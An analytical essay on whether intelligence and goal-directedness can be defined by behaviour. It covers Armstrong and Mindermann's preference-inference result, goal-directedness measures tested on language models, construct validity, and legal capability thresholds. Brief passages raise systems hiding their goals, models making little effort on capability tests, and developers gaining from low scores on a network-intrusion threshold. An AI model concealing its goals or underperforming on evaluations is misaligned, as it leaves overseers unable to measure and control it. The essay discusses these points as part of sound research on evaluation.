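Attempts to define purpose by behaviour are older than AI. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object through the changes it makes in its surroundings and how these depend on outside events, without considering its internal structure. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work, in which they tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

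"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship qualifies because it corrects its course whenever it drifts off target. An ordinary clock doesn't qualify, even though its owner has a purpose for it, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position.

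The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition covers far too much, since almost any movement ends in some definite relation to something. A river would seem to seek the sea. Requiring the object to correct its course excludes a falling stone, but may not exclude a river that fills up behind a dam and spills round it. Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that do not exist. An alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone acts with a purpose, although there is no stone to reach. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, defended studying people and machines by the same methods. This is a reasonable defence of applying the word "purpose" to machines, but it does not help an observer find out what the alchemist is looking for.

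### One path, three explanations

Any behaviour is optimal under some ranking of outcomes, because we can always put whatever the system did at the top. If we rank lying still highest, Yudkowsky's formula gives a motionless rock as much optimization power as the number of possible outcomes allows. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Optimization*, but added that it seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and that similar things often want similar things. An observer can therefore guess a system's goal and check the guess against what the system does next.

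*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that two observers can know exactly what a system would do in every situation and still disagree about its goal. The paper divides the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the system's skill, biases and mistakes, and observers see only the actions it produces.

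Take a robot in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine squares. It moves right twice and up twice, which brings it to a charger in the top right corner. Call the reward function that favours these moves *R*. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for the move it makes | Reward for any other move | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker of *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
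| Perfectly incompetent seeker of −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Reflex with no goal | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule |

The competent robot, the incompetent robot and the reflex all take the same path. On it, the competent robot gets 4, the most it could get, and the incompetent robot gets −4, the least it could get. The reflex has nothing to gain or lose.

If the charger is moved and the robot still finds it, this again fits both a robot that wants to reach the charger and one that wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst move. The result rules out a robot that follows a fixed list of four moves, but not one that follows a longer list with an entry for every position of the charger. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner may ignore the rewards.

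### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the right one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Turning the competent seeker of *R* into the incompetent seeker of −*R* takes only two minus signs. The reflex would be much more complex if it needed a very long list, but it can instead contain a program that works out where the competent robot would go, and then go there. If the competent explanation takes 10,000 bits, the reflex might take 10,050.

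This reflex is strange because it calculates the way to the charger. Someone who could inspect the robot's program might object that the robot does have the goal, and that calling the behaviour a reflex only moves the goal from the reward function into the planner. That is a fair objection to the word "reflex", but an observer who sees only the robot's movements has no basis for raising it.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the realistic explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic account of what people want has to treat this effect as a bias, specify its strength and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that says people want to do exactly what they do needs none of these details. Armstrong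 and Mindermann argue for this claim about complexity but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language, much as universal intelligence depends on a reference machine.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. For instance, when someone touches a hot stove and screams, we assume she made a mistake, not that she wanted to burn herself.

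### What this means for measuring intelligence

An observer can predict the robot's behaviour without knowing whether its goal is *R* or −*R*, but someone who wants to help it has to know whether to carry it towards the charger or away from it. A tester measuring how well the robot achieves its goals also needs to know which goal it has, because it does perfectly by *R* and as badly as possible by −*R*.

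Dennett's strategy deals with this by assuming that the system acts fairly sensibly. This works well for predicting behaviour, but it makes the measurement circular, because a tester who infers a system's goals by assuming it is competent will then find it competent at achieving them.

A low score is ambiguous in the same way. A student who hands in a blank exam paper may know nothing, or may want to leave early. Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. In an example from *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), an agent that helps another could be altruistic, expecting a favour in return, or building a coalition. These motives may produce the same actions until the other agent has nothing left to offer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new surroundings from its past behaviour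 alone, even assuming that a model of the world guides its actions.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have still tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. They compare how well two hypotheses predict the mouse's moves: that it is after the cheese, with whatever level of competence fits best, and that it moves at random. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, its score is

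ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A mouse that goes the right way half the time scores 0. One that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign for doing worse than chance would fix this, but leaving it out has some merit, because a mouse has to know where the cheese is to avoid it every time. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, which is useful evidence of ability even if we are unsure what the mouse wants.

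MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on simulated agents that had to reach a goal in a windy grid without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agents' moves became more random. It also fell as the goal grew from one square to as many as four, although the agents still behaved optimally, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. When the program instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those.

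The result therefore depends on which goals the tester considers. If the candidates include "doing exactly what it does", any system that never acts at random gets the top score, as a rock would if its goal were to lie still. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text would not tell us much. A tester has to name outcomes that are separate from the actions themselves, and may miss the one that matters.

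### Separating effort from ability

The mouse's score does not show whether a low value comes from clumsiness or indifference. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

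In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. To find out what the model could do, researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if all its estimates were that accurate. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model has then gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

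They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The two GPT-4 models built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out the arrangement, so their goal-directedness was lower.

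The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. A model can do a task badly and still score high if it does as well as its abilities allow, so the score reflects more than skill. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its performance still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

This method still measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early may be effectively pursuing the goal of brevity instead. The method also assumes that a small task reveals a model's full ability. If a model makes little effort on the small task too, the tester will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

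### Looking inside

A system that fails because it is wrong about its surroundings may still be pursuing the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time, on grids written as text and 7 to 15 squares wide. The share of its moves that were on a shortest path fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

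They also put a key in some grids. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always picked up the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. An observer who saw only those runs might conclude that the model wanted keys.

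To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The reconstructions got about 70 per cent of the squares right. They showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but were vague about walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, ranging from 37.4 to 88.4 per cent across different kinds of grid.

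So some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible moves based on a wrong map of the grid. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, and a careless move can fit a wrong map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction missed some of what the model used. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations at a single layer, the model's choices did not change, so it is unclear whether the model was using the map they had found.

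### Goals that nobody can make out

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none looks the same as a mouse wandering, which is the alchemist's problem again. Even when a mouse runs straight to the cheese, it may want that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. A second mouse makes the first one's goal even harder to identify, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing.

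Experiments can settle some of these questions. A researcher can swap the cheese for bread, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Each experiment rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought of, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the list of candidate goals. But researchers who agree on a list and a procedure can still get the same answer, which is all an operational definition requires.

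None of this suggests that an intelligent system must have goals that others can discern. A spy who works for years as a clerk may completely mislead her colleagues about what she wants, which takes ability. A person could even arrange stones every day to match a secret list of random patterns, and other people would see only disorder even if she matched every pattern perfectly. Her goals do have to last long enough for her to carry them out.

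Sutton could reply that a goal is only a description useful to an observer. But anyone who had the woman's list would find it useful for predicting where every stone would go. If a goal only has to be discernible to someone with enough information, the spy and the woman with the stones both have goals, and the requirement excludes almost no intelligent systems.

Intelligence is harder to recognise and measure when the system's goal is not visible. The tester has to either give the system a reason to pursue a chosen goal, as researchers do when they feed a rat for the right response, or assume something about what goals it already has. Even if the system hides its goals or ignores the tester's, a consistently high score on a difficult task is good evidence of ability because it is unlikely to happen by accident, but a low score may show only that the system was pursuing a different goal.

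## Does intelligence need an operational definition at all?

A definition of intelligence has to classify low scorers as well as high ones, so a test makes a poor definition if its low scorers may simply have been pursuing a different goal. McCarthy doubted that researchers should look for an operational definition of intelligence at all. In an unpublished note of December 1983 headed "Defining intelligence", he pointed out that physicists do not try to define the charmed quark operationally.

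Nobody has isolated a quark. In 1974 two laboratories found a particle that lasted much longer than expected for its mass, and physicists explained it as a charmed quark bound to its antiparticle. The same theory predicted other particles containing a charmed quark, and experimenters found some of them two years later. The word "charmed" gets its meaning from this theory, not from a single measuring procedure.

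McCarthy thought that intelligence might be similar, since no law of nature guarantees that creatures that evolve intelligence can directly observe the basic components of their world. He described intelligence together with understanding, belief and goals, and defined none of them separately. In his account, an intelligent entity is good at understanding what it observes or is told about its situation and, assuming it has goals, at deciding what to do. Understanding means drawing appropriate inferences from what one believes, so successful action can demonstrate understanding but is not the same thing. He wrote that only the whole set of concepts connects with behaviour.

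A traveller waiting on the wrong platform may have misheard an announcement, trust an old timetable, or want to miss her train. Her waiting fits all three explanations, but each predicts a different reaction if someone tells her that the platform has changed. In the late 1970s McCarthy made a similar point about a determined behaviourist trying to figure out a computer. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each of the computer's qualities separately in terms of behaviour. If she supposed all at once that it had a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control unit, and a way to take in and give out data, she could make predictions and check them.

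The weakness of this approach is that a loose enough set of concepts can explain anything. If the traveller stays where she is, we can always say she did not believe what she heard. McCarthy's two sentences about intelligence predict very little until someone adds detail.

The added theory can be modest, however. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One says the pupil failed to bend his knees, and the other says he kept his weight off the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a rough theory of skiing in which the question has a definite answer. McCarthy proposed defining mental qualities in this way, relative to an approximate theory, and accepted that such a definition can't be more precise than the theory.

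### The platinum bar

McCarthy remarked in the late 1970s that even the people who propose operational definitions do not take them seriously. Suppose someone defines length by a procedure that uses a certain platinum bar, and a school of physicists and philosophers becomes attached to the definition. A few years later a critic shows that it lacks some desirable property and suggests a change, and everyone accepts it. If the procedure had been what they meant by length, they would have refused the change and said that the new concept might be useful but was not length.

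The definition of the metre has changed in this way. From 1889 it was the length of a platinum-iridium bar kept near Paris. In 1960 physicists redefined it as a set number of wavelengths of light from krypton, and in October 1983 as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

Bridgman could reply that physicists kept the name "length" because the new procedures gave the same results as the old, within experimental error. But that doesn't explain why anyone wanted new procedures. Someone who worries that the bar may have shrunk already thinks of length as something the bar measures imperfectly. Physicists could question the bar's accuracy because they had a well-tested theory of what affects metal bars. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so it is harder to say whether a new intelligence test improves on an old one or measures something else.

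### A test as one fallible indicator

Psychologists had already faced this problem when they set standards for publishing tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses qualities that no accepted procedure defines. For example, a researcher who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not define it as the time since an animal's last meal, because that ignores how much energy the animal has used.

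On this view, a test is one fallible indicator of the quality. To judge the test, researchers write down how they think the quality relates to other qualities and to things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of laws a nomological network. The network has to yield predictions, and researchers can trust the test more as those predictions come true.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are. A sceptic may suggest that the test measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat. But then the scores should be related to social class and career aims. If they are not, the sceptic's explanation becomes unlikely.

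A measure can become more trustworthy than the evidence that first supported it. People originally judged heat by touch, and they first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. They later found that different observers got the same reading, that a given material always melted at nearly the same reading, and that a theory of moving molecules explained why. Now we believe the thermometer when it disagrees with our hand. Psychologists likewise first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores generally agreed with teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would respond to three teachers calling a child with an IQ of 135 stupid by looking for whatever was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back his schoolwork. The thermometer had better support, though, because nothing in psychology explained test scores as well as the theory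 of molecules explained heat.

This approach also avoids Bridgman's conclusion that each way of measuring something defines a separate concept. Physicists need different instruments to measure the sun and the air in a room, but they call both results temperature because one theory covers them.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how such a network might change the meaning of "intelligence". An investigator tries seven tests, and four of them correlate with one another: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, and finding similarities. Reaction time, telling apart two touches on the skin, and dividing a line in half do not correlate with anything. The investigator concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a test with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, correlates strongly with the four, and the investigator has to reconsider that conclusion.

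When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or someone may have botched the experiment. Researchers who respond by changing the theory have in effect redefined the quality, and Cronbach and Meehl require them to check the new version on fresh data. This rule prevents the endless adjustment that McCarthy's looser proposal would allow. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that nobody therefore knows how valid many popular measures are.

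### What this would require for AI

Researchers who say that a language model can reason would first have to state what else it should be able to do if that is true. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends working out these expectations, as a nomological network, before building any benchmark. For reasoning, the network would include narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and related abilities, such as working memory. He would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, because people who hear that a model reasons will expect of it what they would expect of a person. He accepts that the network for machines may turn out to be different.

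Scores then have to agree with each other where the network implies they should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that scores on several mathematics benchmarks, including MATH and FrontierMath, should converge to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning. But convergence isn't enough to show that they do. Suppose two of them correlate at 0.9 across 40 models, but both also correlate at 0.9 with a test of French vocabulary. All three may then reflect little more than the size of the models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore asks whether a test's findings correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena".

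Freiesleben points out that researchers can easily give one model many tests, which is difficult with people. But 40 models are less independent of each other than 40 unrelated people, because many share training data or come from the same earlier model. Their scores may rise and fall together for that reason.

Cronbach and Meehl's advice on coaching also applies to training for a benchmark. Coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score counts in favour of the test, while coaching that improves only the score counts against it. A developer could train a model on ARC puzzles and then see whether it gets better at unfamiliar work.

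The outcome would be a degree of validity rather than a pass or fail. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle like Maier's, then tentatively at least 0.60², or 36 per cent, is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent.

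GPT-5's uneven scores could mean that the tests measure something different in machines, or that the theory of human intelligence doesn't apply to machines. We can't determine which explanation is right by collecting more scores of the same kind.

### Replacing a vague concept

While trying to define probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed what he called explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a sharper one for scientific use. Because the old concept is inexact, he thought we can only ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, and not whether it is correct. Joseph Chen retells Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, which fits the old usage less well but is more useful in zoology.

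Wang adopted Carnap's four requirements for a working definition of intelligence, one that sets the aim of a research project instead of recording common usage. The definition should be similar to the ordinary concept, so it should cover a normal human, leave room for other kinds of intelligence, and exclude a program that sorts names. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is the time someone takes to run 100 metres. The definition should also be exact, so it can't explain intelligence with equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful in stating general laws or theorems, while Wang wants the definition to guide the people who build the system. A simpler definition is also better because it is easier to use.

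The table applies these criteria to the Turing test (treated as a complete definition), Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and the "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably.

| Criterion | Turing test | Universal intelligence | Employment test |
|---|---|---|---|
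| Similarity | Excludes minds unlike ours | Covers any agent, however much computing it needs | Covers useful work, but one person can do few jobs |
| Exactness | Varies with the judges | Exact once someone picks a reference machine | Varies with the list of jobs and the employer |
| Fruitfulness | Rewards builders for imitating human weaknesses | Supports theorems but gives no practical test | Useful to economists, less so to builders |
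| Simplicity | Easy to explain | A short formula that needs a lot of background | Easy to explain |

Wang objects to universal intelligence mainly because it isn't similar enough to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and people don't usually call it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. He also asks why the jobs in Nilsson's employment test need intelligence when other problems do not. A competent surgeon would score near zero if we tested her on every job now, but higher if we let her retrain first, so the test also needs a rule about training.

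None of the three is best by every criterion, and Wang says researchers decide for themselves how much weight to give each one. He prefers his own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen applied the same four criteria to six definitions and favoured a different one, which combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. The criteria help people say what they disagree about, but the choice of definition still seems to depend a good deal on preference.

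### Leaving the word vague

Minsky thought it better to explain how we use the word than to define it. In *Intelligence*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, an imaginary critic demands a precise definition. Minsky answers that an author should use words as other people do, and that people usually mean the ability to solve hard problems. The critic objects that this would make tiny coral animals intelligent, because they build enormous reefs. Minsky replies that no individual animal works out how to build a reef; each follows a procedure that evolved. He adds that evolution itself doesn't count as intelligent either, because people also use the word to emphasise speed and efficiency.

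He then suggests that intelligence is our name for whichever problem-solving processes "we don't yet understand". Like the unexplored regions of Africa, it disappears as we discover it. This describes well how people often talk, and it helps explain why they keep changing what machines must do to count as intelligent. But it would be a bad standard, because a chess program would be intelligent to the spectators but not to the programmer, and people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Vannacci comes close to using this standard in arguing that engineers know how language models work.

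Some researchers have refused to discuss the subject without a better definition. MIRI quotes Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author from 1969, as saying he did not consider the common notion of human-level intelligence meaningful, and Alan Bundy as calling the concept not well formed. MIRI replies that precise definitions usually come late. Mathematicians used numbers long before set theory properly defined them. Engineers made progress on self-driving cars, which people have talked about vaguely since the 1930s, even though it was never clear whether the term covered a car guided by a buried cable, or one that drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States in 1995.

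But as MIRI notes, those engineers did measure accident rates, speed and how often a car got stuck. They could leave the general term vague because they had exact measures of particular things. AI researchers also have such measures, though MIRI concedes it is hard to tell how much each one contributes to general intelligence.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of current or near-future technologies, when it does not. If she is right, asking how intelligent "AI" is makes little sense, though we could still ask how well a particular model does a particular task.

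### Does a precise measure change the subject?

People who distrust exact measures of intelligence often say that when someone asks whether a machine is intelligent, researchers who use these measures answer a different question that happens to have a numerical answer.

Choi's intelligence density is a good test of this objection because it leads to a surprising conclusion about a simple device. An adder circuit correctly adds any two numbers up to a certain length, yet by Choi's definition it does not know addition. To handle longer numbers it needs more parts, so its description grows in proportion to their length. The logarithm of the number of sums it can do grows in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two, its density, stays constant. A program with rules for carrying digits has a fixed description however long the numbers are, so it does know addition. The circuit and the program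 may still give identical answers to every sum the circuit can handle.

Most people would probably say that either both the circuit and the program know addition or neither does. Choi could reply that zoologists also surprised people when they said that whales were not fish. His distinction does predict that the circuit will fail on longer numbers and that the program, given enough memory, will not. But "generalises" would describe this difference equally well, without the surprise. The verdict also depends on counting every part of the circuit separately. If we may describe it as "a row of *n* identical units", the description hardly grows as *n* increases, and the circuit seems to know addition too. So an exact definition can give a definite answer that depends on how we choose to count.

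One reply to the objection is that there was never a settled subject to change. A chess program is intelligent under some of the 71 definitions Legg and Hutter collected but not under others, so any exact measure will contradict some of them. Carnap found that people arguing about probability had two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both. The word "intelligence" may similarly cover separate concepts, such as being able to do a great deal and learning quickly.

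This reply works only for the disputed cases. People agree that running speed isn't intelligence and that a calculator is less intelligent than a person, so a definition that denied this would have changed the subject. Defining intelligence by a company's profit comes close to that. A researcher can avoid the accusation by giving the measured quantity its own name, as Chollet did with skill-acquisition efficiency, and letting readers decide how much of intelligence it covers. Chen sees a drawback in using one word for different concepts, because "this AI is more intelligent than that one" should mean the same as "she is more intelligent than he is". That is a reason to look for a shared measure, but it doesn't show that one exists.

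### Contracts, laws and safety thresholds

Researchers can revise their concepts as they go, but a judge has to decide whether a clause applied on a particular date. Engineers worked on self-driving cars for decades without an exact definition of one, but officials needed a definition when they had to decide who could test such cars on public roads. California's rules apply to cars at levels 3 to 5 on a scale that the engineering body SAE International published in 2014.

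Such rules seldom need a definition of intelligence as a whole. A contract can name a product or a test score, and a safety law can name the ability that worries legislators. Wang adds that a law should distinguish systems whose designers have completely fixed their behaviour from systems that acquire most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start to run. He thinks the two cannot be regulated in the same way, so a law that refers only to "AI" lacks a distinction it needs.

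Suppose a law requires extra security for any system that can break into a standard test network at least half the time. An examiner allows ten attempts and applies the rule if at least five succeed. A system with a true success rate of 60 per cent will escape the rule about 17 per cent of the time. If the examiner lowers the threshold to four successes, this risk falls to about 5 per cent, but a system with a true rate of 40 per cent will then trigger the rule 62 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, both kinds of error fall to about 2 or 3 per cent. Legislators have to decide which error is worse and how much testing to pay for, and they can't do either if the threshold is vague.

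The procedure also has to specify the harness, the number of attempts, and who tries to get the best performance out of the system, because a developer who wants to avoid the rule gains from a low score. Even then, if breaking into the test network doesn't predict breaking into real ones, everybody can apply the law the same way and still miss the dangerous systems. When legislators choose the test, they therefore need the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for. They also need to name someone who can replace the test when it stops working, as physicists replaced the bar.
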